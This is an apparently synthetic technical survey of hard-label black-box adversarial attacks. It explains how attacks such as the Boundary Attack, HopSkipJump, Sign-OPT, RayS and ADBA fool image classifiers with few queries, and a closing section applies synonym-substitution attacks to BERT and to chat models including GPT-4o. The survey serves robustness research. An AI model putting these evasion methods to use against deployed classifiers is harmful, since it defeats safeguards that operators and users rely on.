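# Hard-label black-box attacks and the reuse of perturbations made on other models

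## What the attacker sees and what counts as success

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are programs, now almost always neural networks, that name what is in a picture. An attacker who has the network's parameters can find an adversarial example quickly by using calculus to work out how to change each pixel. In a hard-label attack, the attacker tries to find one when they can only send the network images and get back a single class name for each. Many papers call this a decision-based attack. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces the setting to the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018.

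Hard-label attacks work, but they often send the target network thousands of images for every picture they alter. An attacker might need to send fewer with the help of another model. The attacker can often download a different network for the same task, and a change that fools one network sometimes fools another. The attacker might reuse a finished change as it is, start a search from it, or use the other network's gradients to guide the search. Whether any of these methods greatly reduces the number of images sent depends on what the target network returns and on what counts as success, and papers differ on both.

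### From image to label

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. We call the list x and its length d. The classifier uses x to compute one real number per class, and these numbers are the logits z₁, z₂ and so on. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of class i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes. The predicted class, or top-1 label, is the class with the largest probability.

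Suppose a classifier knows three classes, and an attacker tries two changes to a picture of a cat.

| Image | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Probabilities | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.10 | cat |
| First change | 1.7, 1.3, 0.1 | 0.53, 0.36, 0.11 | cat |
| Second change | 1.4, 1.6, 0.1 | 0.40, 0.49, 0.11 | dog |

An attacker who sees the probabilities can tell that the first change helped, because the cat's lead over the dog fell from 42 points to 18. An attacker who sees only labels gets "cat" both times and cannot tell whether the change helped, hurt or did nothing. Attackers with scores usually track the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. In this example it goes from 1.0 to 0.4 to −0.2. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) uses the margin as the loss to minimize and counts the attack as successful when the margin turns negative.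 An attacker who has probabilities instead of logits can compute the same margin as the natural logarithm of their ratio, since ln(0.66/0.24) is also about 1.0.

The victim is the network under attack. A query is one input sent to the victim and the answer it returns. A surrogate is a different model that the attacker has in full and can differentiate. The perturbation is the change δ that turns x into x′ = x + δ, and it transfers if it was computed on one model and succeeds on another. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim assigns x′ to any wrong class, but a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim assigns it to one particular class. If the target for an image of a cat is "fox", for example, the answer "dog" is a failure.

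The targeted version is much harder when there are many classes. Yuan and colleagues moved images along directions set by unrelated pictures, up to the full range of pixel values, and checked whether each direction ever led to a randomly chosen class. This happened for 21% of the directions on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 0.5% on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

### What comes back from a query

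In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 black-box attacks by what each assumes about the attacker. Their taxonomy has four axes: whether the attacker may query the victim before sending the final input, what a query returns, how closely the attacker's data resemble the victim's training data, and how much data the attacker has. The table below lists the settings given by the first two axes, with full access added at the top. The last column shows what the attacker would learn about the original cat picture.

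| Setting | What the attacker has | Answer for the cat |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | All parameters and gradients | Everything, including how each pixel moves each logit |
| Score-based | Queries that return a score for every class | 0.66, 0.24, 0.10 |
| Top-k (here k = 1) | Queries that return scores for the k likeliest classes | cat, 0.66 |
| Hard-label | Queries that return the top class | cat |
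| No-query | No contact before the final attempt | Nothing |

The last row covers a malware author who cannot run the victim's detector and so has to rely on transfer or something like it. Suya and colleagues imagine the opposite extreme, a model that runs inside an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own machine, where the attacker can query it without limit but cannot see its parameters. In most cases the attacker can make some queries, but rate limits, fees, or the wish to avoid notice restrict how many.

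Recent papers keep these categories but tend to drop the middle one, top-k. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) includes only scores and labels. Yet Suya and colleagues consider top-k the most likely case for an attack on a deployed service, and they found just one earlier attack designed for it. They built another by adapting Square Attack, a score-based random search, and tested it on targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries and only the top class's confidence visible. It beat the earlier top-k attack but mostly lost to SignFlip, a hard-label attack that doesn't use the confidence. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so this result shows only that, as of 2023, nobody had worked out how to use a partial score well.

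Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, write that cloud vision services and biometric recognisers often reveal only the final decision. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that this is typical of real applications, which looks overstated for general image tagging. When Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) attacked Google Cloud Vision in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, it usually returned ten labels ranked by probability. Suya and colleagues cite another commercial service, Clarifai, which returned scores for up to 200 classes.

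Some services have good reasons to return only a label. Customers of a face recogniser that answers "match" or "no match" want nothing more. If a system has tens of thousands of classes, a full list of scores would use bandwidth and be useless to ordinary users, though this is a reason for a short answer and not necessarily for a label alone. Xu and colleagues say that some commercial platforms hide their scores on purpose. The better argument for studying the hard-label case is that an attack that needs only labels can also be run against every service that returns more, so the argument holds however few services return only labels.

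The remaining two axes, which concern data, matter for surrogates. Suya and colleagues treat a downloaded model as indirect access to its training data. An attacker who has no images, but has a network trained on the same dataset as the victim, therefore still benefits from complete overlap. They consider no overlap the closest description of commercial services, whose training data are proprietary.

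For complete score access, their table lists more than ten attacks that use a pretrained surrogate to save queries, but for hard labels it lists none. Hard-label attacks that use surrogates already existed when the taxonomy appeared, and they were competitive. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) names three, the oldest of which is the Biased Boundary Attack from 2019. Another of the three, CISA, performed best of all the decision-based attacks compared in *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023).

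The term "hard-label" describes only the victim's answer to a query, and attackers in this setting may have other resources. GuidedRay, for example, uses no surrogate model but needs at least one image that the victim already assigns to the target class.

### How large a change is

Without a limit on the perturbation, the problem is trivial, since the attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog. Two norms are standard for measuring the size of δ. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the d values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single value.

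ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets permit very different changes. A common ℓ∞ budget is 16/255, or 16 steps on the usual 0–255 scale of pixel brightness. If every value in a 224 by 224 colour image changes by that much, the ℓ2 size of the change is (16/255) × √150,528, or about 24.3. An ℓ2 budget of half that size would rule out this faint change across the whole image, but it would allow the attacker to turn about 50 pixels from black to white, which changes each of their values by about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget.

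For ℓ2, the threshold in much of this literature is √(0.001 d). It amounts to a mean squared change of 0.001 per value, so a typical change of about 0.032, or 8 brightness steps out of 255. For 224 by 224 colour images, d = 150,528 and the threshold is √150.5, about 12.3. For 299 by 299, d = 268,203 and it is about 16.4. Cai and colleagues give the figure as 3,128, which looks like a far looser limit and is the same one: they leave pixels on the 0–255 scale, and 255 × 12.27 is about 3,128. (They describe d as the number of pixels, but the sum only comes out if one counts all three colours.)

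Comparing distortion across image sizes can mislead in the same way. Xu and colleagues ran HopSkipJumpAttack, a standard hard-label method, against Inception-v4 at 299 by 299 and a Swin Transformer at 224 by 224. After 6,000 queries per image, the mean ℓ2 distortion was 17.92 on both. Spread evenly over the image, that is about 9 brightness steps per pixel value on the first network and 12 on the second, a noticeably bigger change to the smaller image.

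### Two definitions of success

Write Φ(x′) = 1 if the victim's label for x′ is one the attacker wants and 0 if it is not. Attacks then pursue one of two goals:

- **Fixed budget:** find any x′ with Φ(x′) = 1 and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, using at most Q queries.
- **Smallest change:** minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to Φ(x′) = 1.

*AttackBench* (2024) calls the second goal the more complex problem, since the attacker must find an adversarial input and then also shrink the change. Zheng and colleagues define score-based attacks by the first goal and decision-based attacks by the second, and the split follows from what each attacker can see. An attacker who sees scores can start at the original image and check that the margin falls while moving away from it. A hard-label attacker gets "cat" for every query near the original, so they usually start from an input the victim already gets wrong and work back towards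 the original, keeping close to the decision boundary, where the label changes.

A smallest-change attack has in a sense succeeded before its search begins, because it starts from an image that is already adversarial, though very different from the original. Papers on these attacks therefore report the distortion that remains after a given number of queries. A fixed-budget attack can stop at the first image that fools the model within the budget, so papers report the share of images that fooled the model and the number of queries used. The size of the change at that point is a poor guide to how small it could have been.

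If the distortion for every image is known, one can convert the first kind of result into the second, because the success rate at budget ε is the share of images whose distortion is at most ε. The mean distortion is not enough for this. If one attack reaches distortions of 10, 10, 10 and 30 on four images and another reaches 13 on all four, the second has the lower mean, 13 against 15. But at a budget of 12.3, the first succeeds on three images and the second on none.

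This also happens in published results, on a smaller scale. Xu and colleagues attacked CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, and reported both measures. After 4,000 queries per image, their method, PARS-OPT, had a mean distortion of 12.25, against 12.66 for the older Prior-OPT, with both methods guided by the same two surrogates. Prior-OPT had the higher success rate, 65.6% against 65.1%. That gap is too small to show which method is better, but the two measures rank them in opposite orders. The mismatch is clearer for Sign-OPT, which uses no surrogate. Between 2,000 and 10,000 queries, its mean distortion fell by more than a quarter, from 49.4 to 35.7, while its success rate rose only from 15.2% to 19.4%. Most of the reduction in distortion was on images that were still far outside the budget.

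Changing the budget can reorder things as well. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, plotted the share of images that defended models still classify correctly as the permitted change grows. The curves of different models can cross, so a ranking at one ε need not hold at another. When they moved ε away from the usual reference value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places under the ℓ2 norm. These are rankings of defences under attacks that use gradients, but the same arithmetic applies to rankings of hard-label attacks. (Their "queries" count forward and backward passes through the model, so their query figures do not compare with those of a black-box attack.)

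Which kind of method works best also seems to depend on the attacker's goal. According to Suya and colleagues, attacks that estimate a gradient do better at minimising the change to the input, while gradient-free searches tend to do better within a fixed budget, especially under ℓ∞.

*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) includes a table of results for two hard-label attacks on the same classifier. RayS left 49.8% of images correctly classified, and SurFree left 100%. However, RayS had an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, while SurFree had an ℓ2 budget of 2. For any image with more than about 1,000 pixel values, the RayS budget permits larger ℓ2 changes than SurFree's, so the table doesn't show that RayS is the stronger attack.

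Some recent work combines the two goals. GuidedRay minimises the distance to the target class, but Yuan and colleagues count a run as a success only if that distance falls within ε before the queries run out. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) likewise aims to meet a perturbation budget by minimising a distance. This is reasonable but can waste queries, because shrinking the change further once an image is within the budget lowers the mean distortion without raising the success rate.

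## How a search works on labels alone

Near the original image, almost every small change leaves the victim's label the same, so a hard-label attacker can't tell which changes bring the image closer to the decision boundary. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) explain in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that the usual margin, when computed from labels instead of scores, becomes a step function, which is flat everywhere except at the decision boundary, where it jumps.

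Hard-label attackers search at the boundary because a tiny change there can switch the label. Ma and colleagues divide the methods into boundary searches, which move an image along the boundary, and ray searches, which look for the direction in which the boundary is closest to the original image.

### Finding the boundary

Suppose the original image x is a cat and the attacker has another image, x̃, that is at an ℓ2 distance of 60 from x and that the victim labels "dog". Every point on the line between them is a blend, x + α(x̃ − x), where α runs from 0 (the cat) to 1 (the dog). The attacker queries the midpoint, α = 0.5. If the victim returns "dog", the label must change somewhere between 0 and 0.5, and if it returns "cat", between 0.5 and 1.

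Suppose the label changes at α = 0.3. Queries at 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125 return "dog", "cat", "dog" and "dog". The attacker now knows that the change lies between 0.25 and 0.3125, or between 15 and 18.75 units from the original. Each query in this binary search halves the interval, so ten queries cut it by a factor of 1,024 and place the boundary to within 0.06 units.

Binary search finds a place where the label changes, but not always the nearest one. The line might leave the cat region, cross back into it and leave again, and the search could find either exit. When Cheng, Le and colleagues have no idea where the boundary lies, they move outwards from the original in even steps until the label changes, then run a binary search within the last step. This takes more queries, and it can miss a region only if it is narrower than one step.

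The attacker also needs a starting image x̃. In a targeted attack, it can be any image that the victim assigns to the target class. In an untargeted attack, random noise usually works, since the victim is unlikely to give it the same label as the original image.

### Moving along the boundary

The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), the preprint of their 2018 paper, is a random walk. The attacker starts from an adversarial image far from the original and repeats two moves:

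1. **Sideways.** Draw random noise, scale it to a small fraction of the current distance from the original, and add it in such a way that the distance doesn't change. Query the result. If the victim now gives the original label, discard the move and draw again.
2. **Inwards.** If the image is still adversarial, move it slightly towards the original and query again. Keep the new image if it is adversarial and discard it otherwise.

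The attacker adjusts both step sizes during the search. A smooth boundary is nearly flat up close, so about half of all short, random sideways steps land on the adversarial side. If far fewer than half succeed, the steps are long enough for the boundary's curve to matter, and the attacker shortens them. If about half or more succeed, the attacker lengthens them. The attacker also shortens the inward step when it fails too often, and the attack has converged when this step is close to zero.

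In one of their targeted examples, Brendel and colleagues started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved it towards a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only a cat in the image, but the network still classified it as a Dalmatian. Running the attack to convergence on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, took an average of 1.2 million queries per image. DeepFool, an attack that uses the network's gradients, needed 7 forward passes and 37 backward passes.

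The final perturbations were about as small as those from gradient attacks. The median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, against 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini–Wagner attack, another standard gradient method. Cheng, Le and colleagues object that the Carlini–Wagner attack used a single fixed setting in this comparison, and that it finds smaller perturbations than the random walk when the setting is tuned for each image. The DeepFool figure doesn't depend on that setting, so the random walk still seems to get close to what gradients can achieve, though it needs an enormous number of queries.

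Much of this cost comes from throwing answers away. When a sideways step fails, the attacker has found out that this direction leads back into the cat region, and then discards the information. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures too. Each round of their attack has three steps:

1. **Return to the boundary.** Run a binary search from the current adversarial image towards the original, stopping just on the adversarial side.
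2. **Estimate the way in.** Query B random points very close to that image. If u₁, …, u_B are the random directions, and φ is +1 when the victim's label is adversarial and −1 when it isn't, the average of φ·u over all the points approximates the direction that leads most directly into the adversarial region. This is the direction of the gradient, and it is perpendicular to the boundary.
3. **Jump.** Move in that direction by the current distance from the original divided by √t, where t is the number of the round. If the result isn't adversarial, halve the step until it is.

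An image with only two pixel values is enough to show the effect. Put the original at (0, 0), and let the victim give a wrong label wherever the two values add up to 10 or more. The current boundary point is (10, 0), at a distance of 10. The attacker tries four random directions:

| Direction u | Label nearby | Contribution φ·u |
|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.80) | wrong | (0.60, 0.80) |
| (0.80, −0.60) | wrong | (0.80, −0.60) |
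| (−0.96, 0.28) | original | (0.96, −0.28) |
| (0.28, −0.96) | original | (−0.28, 0.96) |

The average contribution is (0.52, 0.22). The true perpendicular has two equal components, so the estimate is off by about 22 degrees. In the first round, the attacker moves 10 units in the estimated direction, to about (19.2, 3.9). A binary search back towards the original then finds the boundary at about (8.3, 1.7), which is 8.5 units from the original. The smallest possible distance is 7.07, at (5, 5), where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. Chen and colleagues prove that the search converges to a point of this kind, but their proof assumes two classes and an attacker who knows the true gradient.

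In practice, the image is still slightly inside the adversarial region when the binary search ends, so the model may give most nearby points the wrong label. If it mislabels 90 out of 100, the plain average mostly reflects which 90 directions were sampled. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the mean label, here 0.8, before averaging. This gives each of the 90 common labels a weight of 0.2 and each of the 10 rare labels a weight of −1.8.

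B, the number of queries used to estimate each direction, starts at 100 and grows with √t, where t is the round number. For the ℓ2 version, Chen and colleagues set a precision that requires 26 halvings per binary search on a 224 by 224 colour image. The first ten rounds take about 2,250 queries to estimate directions, about 260 to return to the boundary, and a few for the jumps.

The random points must lie extremely close to the boundary point. Chen and colleagues place them at a distance equal to the image's distance from the original divided by d. If the image is at a distance of 10 from the original, this changes each pixel value by less than a ten-thousandth of a brightness step. Ordinary image files round pixel values to whole steps, and the rounding error would be much larger than this change, so the published method assumes a victim that accepts fractional pixel values.

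Chen and colleagues compared three attacks on ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet images from ten classes. OPT is the first ray search, explained below. The figures are median ℓ2 distances after a given number of queries.

| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT | Untargeted | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
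| HopSkipJump | Untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack | Targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| OPT | Targeted | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| HopSkipJump | Targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

With the common perturbation budget of 12.3, untargeted HopSkipJump succeeds on at least half of the images within 1,000 queries. The targeted version is still at 38.79, well above that budget, after 5,000 queries. Chen and colleagues say this is because a targeted attack has a harder goal and starts from an arbitrary picture of the target class, from which the search may end in a poor local minimum. A better starting picture might therefore save many queries.

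Later boundary searches keep this outline and change the geometry or the sampling. According to Xu and colleagues, QEBA draws HopSkipJump's random directions from a smaller set, such as smooth, low-frequency patterns, and GeoDA treats the boundary as locally flat when estimating its perpendicular. Tangent Attack replaces the straight jump with a move to a tangent point on an imaginary hemisphere, and CGBA looks for the next boundary point along a semicircle in a two-dimensional plane. SurFree and Triangle Attack do without a gradient estimate. SurFree tries directions chosen by geometric rules, while Triangle Attack uses the law of sines to pick a candidate closer to the original, without having to return to the boundary each time. Both work with low-frequency patterns, as QEBA can.

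### Searching over directions

A ray search replaces the problem with one that has a smooth answer. For a direction θ, let g(θ) be the distance from the original x to the first adversarial point along θ:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x + λ·θ/‖θ‖ is adversarial.

If the ray never reaches an adversarial point, g(θ) is infinite. The attacker looks for the θ with the smallest g(θ), and the adversarial example is the point at that distance along the ray. Although labels are discrete, g(θ) is a real number that usually changes only slightly when the ray turns slightly. An attacker can therefore minimise it with standard methods that need only a function's values, not its gradients.

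OPT, the attack that Cheng, Le and colleagues built on this idea, estimates the gradient of g from differences. The attacker draws a random direction u, measures g(θ) and g(θ + βu) for a small β, and computes

(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β · u.

They average 20 such estimates and move θ in the opposite direction. To measure each new distance, they start from the last known value, move outwards or inwards by 1% at a time until the label changes, and finish with a binary search. Because β is small, the two distances are nearly equal, so the binary search has to be precise enough to tell them apart. Even at an optimistic ten queries per distance, the 20 directions take 200 queries before θ moves.

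Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, noticed that one query is enough to find out whether g goes up or down. The attacker already knows g(θ), so they query the point at exactly that distance along the new direction:

x + g(θ) · (θ + βu)/‖θ + βu‖.

If the victim still gives the original label, the boundary is further out along the new direction, and the sign of the difference is +1. If the label changes, the ray has already crossed the boundary, so g is smaller in that direction and the sign is −1. The gradient estimate is the sum of sign·u over q random directions u, and the update is θ ← θ − η × (that sum). The attacker chooses the step size η by trying several values.

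In the two-value example, θ = (1, 0) gives g(θ) = 10. With u = (0, 1) and β = 0.1, the new direction is (1, 0.1), and the point at distance 10 along it is about (9.95, 1.00). Its values add up to 10.95, so the label is wrong and the sign is −1. An attacker using Sign-OPT stops after this one query. An attacker using OPT would need about seven more to find the new distance, 9.14, to two decimals if they already knew it was between 9 and 10. The Sign-OPT estimate is −1 × (0, 1), so subtracting it with a step size of 0.5 gives θ = (1, 0.5). The distance along this ray is 7.45, close to the minimum of 7.07.

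If the random direction had been (0, −1), the query would have landed at about (9.95, −1.00), where the values add up to 8.95. The model would have returned the original label, and the sign would have been +1. This gives the same update, so a direction that makes things worse is as useful as one that makes them better.

Cheng, Singh and colleagues use q = 200 random directions per update, which is very few for an image with d = 150,528 values. Ma and colleagues derived the accuracy of the resulting gradient estimate. If the directions are perpendicular to one another, the expected cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is very nearly √(2q/(πd)). Here that is about 0.029, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. The attack still works because even a slightly aligned estimate shortens the distance a little, and the attacker repeats the update many times.

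By the formula above, using only signs causes a modest loss of accuracy, although Xu and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both write that it sacrifices a great deal. If the attacker knew the exact differences along the same 200 directions, the cosine would rise only to √(200/150,528), about 0.036, so the signs alone give four-fifths of the alignment. OPT's 20 exact differences give at most 0.012 and take at least as many queries as the 200 signs. The main source of error is the number of pixels, which is also why QEBA and SurFree use low-frequency patterns. If the attacker varies only a 56 by 56 grid and stretches it to full size, d falls to 9,408 and the cosine rises to about 0.12, provided the true gradient consists mostly of such coarse patterns.

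Cheng, Singh and colleagues also tried combining the signs more carefully, by looking for the shortest vector that agrees with all 200 answers. This performed about the same as the plain sum.

On ResNet-50, Sign-OPT reached an average distance of 2.99 after 30,000 queries, compared with 16.77 for OPT and 17.40 for the Boundary Attack. At 4,000 queries, Sign-OPT's average was still 23.19, while a variant of the Boundary Attack that draws smoother noise had reached 16.69. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump performed similarly on the smaller images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, although HopSkipJump was slightly faster at the start and Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a smaller change. The similarity is unsurprising because both attacks add up random directions according to the labels of points close to the boundary. They differ in where they sample these points. Sign-OPT's all lie at the same distance from the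 original image, while HopSkipJump's surround the boundary point on all sides.

Published results for the same attack on the same network can differ widely. Chen and colleagues report a median distance of 2.71 for the Boundary Attack after 20,000 queries, so at least half of their images were below 3.0. Cheng, Singh and colleagues found only 16.6% of images below 3.0 after 30,000 queries. A difference between means and medians can't explain this gap, but the starting images probably explain a good part of it. Chen and colleagues gradually mixed noise into the original and stopped as soon as the label changed. In Cheng, Singh and colleagues' experiment, the average distance was still 209.63 after 4,000 queries, so on a 0-to-1 scale a typical pixel value was off by more than half its range. It is therefore much safer to compare results within one paper than across papers.

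The ranking of OPT and the Boundary Attack also varies. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, Cheng, Le and colleagues found that OPT reached a smaller average distance (4.71 after about 127,000 queries) than the Boundary Attack (5.98 after about 123,000). In their targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack did slightly better after about 140,000 queries. Chen and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack did better on ImageNet after 20,000 queries, in both untargeted and targeted attacks.

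A ray search needs only labels, so it also works on models that have no gradients. Cheng, Le and colleagues attacked gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine the answers of many small flowcharts, so their output changes in jumps as the input changes. Having no gradients did not make the trees safer. On handwritten digits, OPT reached an average ℓ2 distance of 0.55 against the trees after about 32,000 queries, compared with 1.05 against a neural network after about 52,000. Later ray searches such as Prior-OPT and ARS-OPT keep g(θ) and improve the gradient estimate or the way θ is updated.

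### Flipping signs for an ℓ∞ budget

An ℓ∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change each pixel value independently by up to ε. If the margin changes roughly linearly with small perturbations, the best strategy is to change every value by the full ε, up or down depending on which helps the attack. The attacker then needs only the sign of each component of the gradient. RayS and ADBA therefore search only directions in which every entry is +1 or −1.

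This restriction would be a poor choice for an ℓ2 budget because it spreads the change evenly over all pixels, whether or not they matter.

There are 2^d patterns of signs, far too many to try. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* gives a bound on how many patterns random guessing would need. Under its most favourable assumption, the bound for CIFAR-10 images, which have only 3,072 values, is about 15 trillion patterns for an even chance of finding one whose cosine with the gradient is at least 0.1.

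In RayS, the attacker flips the signs of whole blocks instead. They start with +1 everywhere, which brightens the entire image, and measure the distance to the boundary by binary search. They split the list of pixel values into halves and flip each half in turn, keeping a flip only if it shortens the distance to the boundary. Next they do the same with quarters, eighths and so on. On a 224 by 224 colour image, the first eight levels contain 510 blocks, and the smallest have 588 values each.

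In this example of the procedure, the image has four values and the margin starts at 2. Raising each value by one unit changes the margin by −3, −1, +2 and −4 respectively. The attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero.

| Step | Signs | Change in margin per unit | Distance to boundary | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | + + + + | −6 | 0.33 | yes |
| Flip first half | − − + + | +2 | none | no |
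| Flip second half | + + − − | −2 | 1.00 | no |
| Flip value 1 | − + + + | 0 | none | no |
| Flip value 2 | + − + + | −4 | 0.50 | no |
| Flip value 3 | + + − + | −10 | 0.20 | yes |
| Flip value 4 | + + − − | −2 | 1.00 | no |

The search ends at 0.20, the best possible distance, because all four changes now lower the margin. The third row of the table also shows a weakness of flipping in blocks. Flipping value 3 alone helps, but flipping it together with value 4 hurts, so the attacker can't discover the good move until the blocks are small enough to separate the two. Block flipping saves more queries the more often neighbouring pixels have the same best sign. They often do in photographs, but equal blocks don't follow the boundaries between regions of the picture. DPAttack, the method proposed in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, changes both the blocks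 and the all-ones start.

*ADBA* (2024) keeps the blocks but uses fewer binary searches. An attacker choosing between two flips only needs to know which distance is shorter, not the exact distances. They query both candidates at the current best distance. If neither is adversarial, they keep the old direction, and if only one is, they switch to it. If both are, they keep querying the pair at shorter distances until one candidate fails or they reach a limit, such as eight steps.

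If the shorter distance is too short, both candidates fail, and if it is too long, both still succeed. Either way, the comparison is a tie. Suppose the two candidates' boundary distances are independent draws from the same distribution, and a share p of that distribution lies below the tested distance. The test then separates the candidates with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is highest, at 50%, when p = ½, so the best distance to test is the median. At p = 0.9, it is only 18%. *ADBA* reaches the same rule by studying how boundary distances are distributed, and its second version, ADBA-md, tests each pair at the median. In tests on six ImageNet networks, both versions needed fewer queries than four other hard-label attacks.

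Ma and colleagues point out that RayS works only for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks. Brightening an entire image far enough will usually produce some wrong label, but we have little reason to expect a particular one.

### Text

None of these searches carries over directly to text. Binary search works on images because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but an attacker can't send a classifier a word halfway between "good" and "decent". The attacker instead replaces words with synonyms and judges the size of the change by the share of words replaced, along with some measure of whether the text keeps its meaning.

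The overall plan still resembles an image attack. The attacker replaces random words until the label flips, restores as many of the original words as possible, and then looks for less conspicuous replacements that keep the label wrong. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reviews four earlier methods for this last step. HLA uses a genetic algorithm on a population of candidate texts. TextHoaxer estimates a gradient in the space of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. LeapAttack moves back and forth between embeddings and actual words. HQA-Attack ranks the positions in the text and uses one intermediate synonym per position to find a promising direction without trying every synonym.

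Guo and colleagues argue that these methods waste queries because they fix one word at a time and seldom return to it. In LBA, the attacker picks one of the replaced words at random and proposes another synonym for it. The attacker then queries the new text with a probability that depends on its fluency, its closeness to the original, and how often changes at that position have flipped the label so far, so most poor proposals are rejected without using a query.

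Each dataset has three query budgets, based on the average number of queries needed by TextFooler, an attack that uses scores. The table gives results against BERT, a language model that predates chatbots, under the smallest budget. TextHoaxer was the best of the earlier hard-label methods on all four datasets.

| Dataset | Average words | Queries allowed | Success rate | Words replaced, TextHoaxer | Words replaced, LBA |
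|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 20 | 50 | 90.66% | 21.56% | 14.03% |
| AG (news) | 43 | 100 | 77.97% | 25.42% | 14.30% |
| YELP (business reviews) | 152 | 200 | 97.13% | 17.22% | 8.15% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 215 | 400 | 87.31% | 14.14% | 4.21% |

All the hard-label methods have the same success rate because they start with the same random replacement step, and once the label has flipped, they all keep it flipped. LBA's advantage is therefore entirely in the quality of the text. On short texts, this advantage shrinks with more queries. At 150 queries on MR, LBA replaced 12.05% of words and HQA-Attack replaced 14.42%, and their scores for similarity of meaning were practically equal.

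TextFooler fooled BERT on only 13.69% of the MR reviews within 50 queries, even though it had access to BERT's scores. It uses its first queries to rank the words by importance and then replaces them one by one, while a hard-label attack starts by replacing many words at once and then reduces the changes. TextFooler's success rate rose to 73.24% by 150 queries, still below the hard-label methods' 94.61%.

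Guo and colleagues also attacked three chat models, all of them old by 2026. With 50 queries per film review, the hard-label methods succeeded on 96.61% of reviews against Vicuna, 89.58% against LLaMA 2 and 71.68% against a version of GPT-4o. LBA replaced 19.78% of the words to fool GPT-4o and 14.88% to fool LLaMA 2.

With a small ℓ∞ budget, an altered picture of a cat almost always still looks like a cat, but replacing 14% of the words in a 20-word review can change its meaning. Ten volunteers who read MR reviews altered by LBA with a budget of 100 queries recognised the original sentiment in only 70.4% of cases, compared with 90.6% for the longer IMDB reviews. In some of the successful attacks on short reviews, the classifier was therefore probably right, because the review's meaning had changed.

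## How many queries the missing scores cost

According to published figures, an attacker without scores needs from about 1.6 times to more than 200 times as many queries as one with scores. The lower figure comes from a formula for how much worse a gradient estimate becomes when the attacker has only signs instead of numerical values. The higher figure comes from a 2018 experiment on one classifier, using a hard-label method that is now outdated.

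### Searching with scores

Take the two-value image again, with the original at (0, 0) and a wrong label wherever the values add up to 10 or more. Let the margin be 10 minus their sum. An attacker who sees the margin moves one unit in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the margin falls from 10 to 8.6. One unit in the direction (0.8, −0.6) lowers it to 9.8. The attacker multiplies each direction by the drop it caused and adds the results:

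1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.2 × (0.8, −0.6) = (1, 1).

This is exactly the direction of the shortest path to the boundary. Finding it took three queries, including one at the original input, all far from the boundary, where labels give no information.

This method is called finite differences, and in its simplest form it is too expensive for real images. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, point out that a 299 by 299 colour image has 268,203 values, so measuring the score on both sides of each one takes 536,406 queries for a single gradient. They used natural evolution strategies (NES) instead, which changes all the pixels at once:

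1. Draw random noise u, with one number per pixel value.
2. Query x + σu and x − σu, where σ is small (0.001 in their experiments).
3. Multiply u by the difference between the two scores.
4. Repeat with fresh noise and average the results to estimate the gradient.
5. Move every pixel value by a fixed step, up or down according to the sign of the estimate, and clip the image to the perturbation budget.

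Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries, or 25 pairs, to estimate each gradient. In 268,203 dimensions, such an estimate typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.01 with the true gradient, which means the two are more than 89 degrees apart. The attack still works because it takes hundreds of steps, and the errors mostly cancel out.

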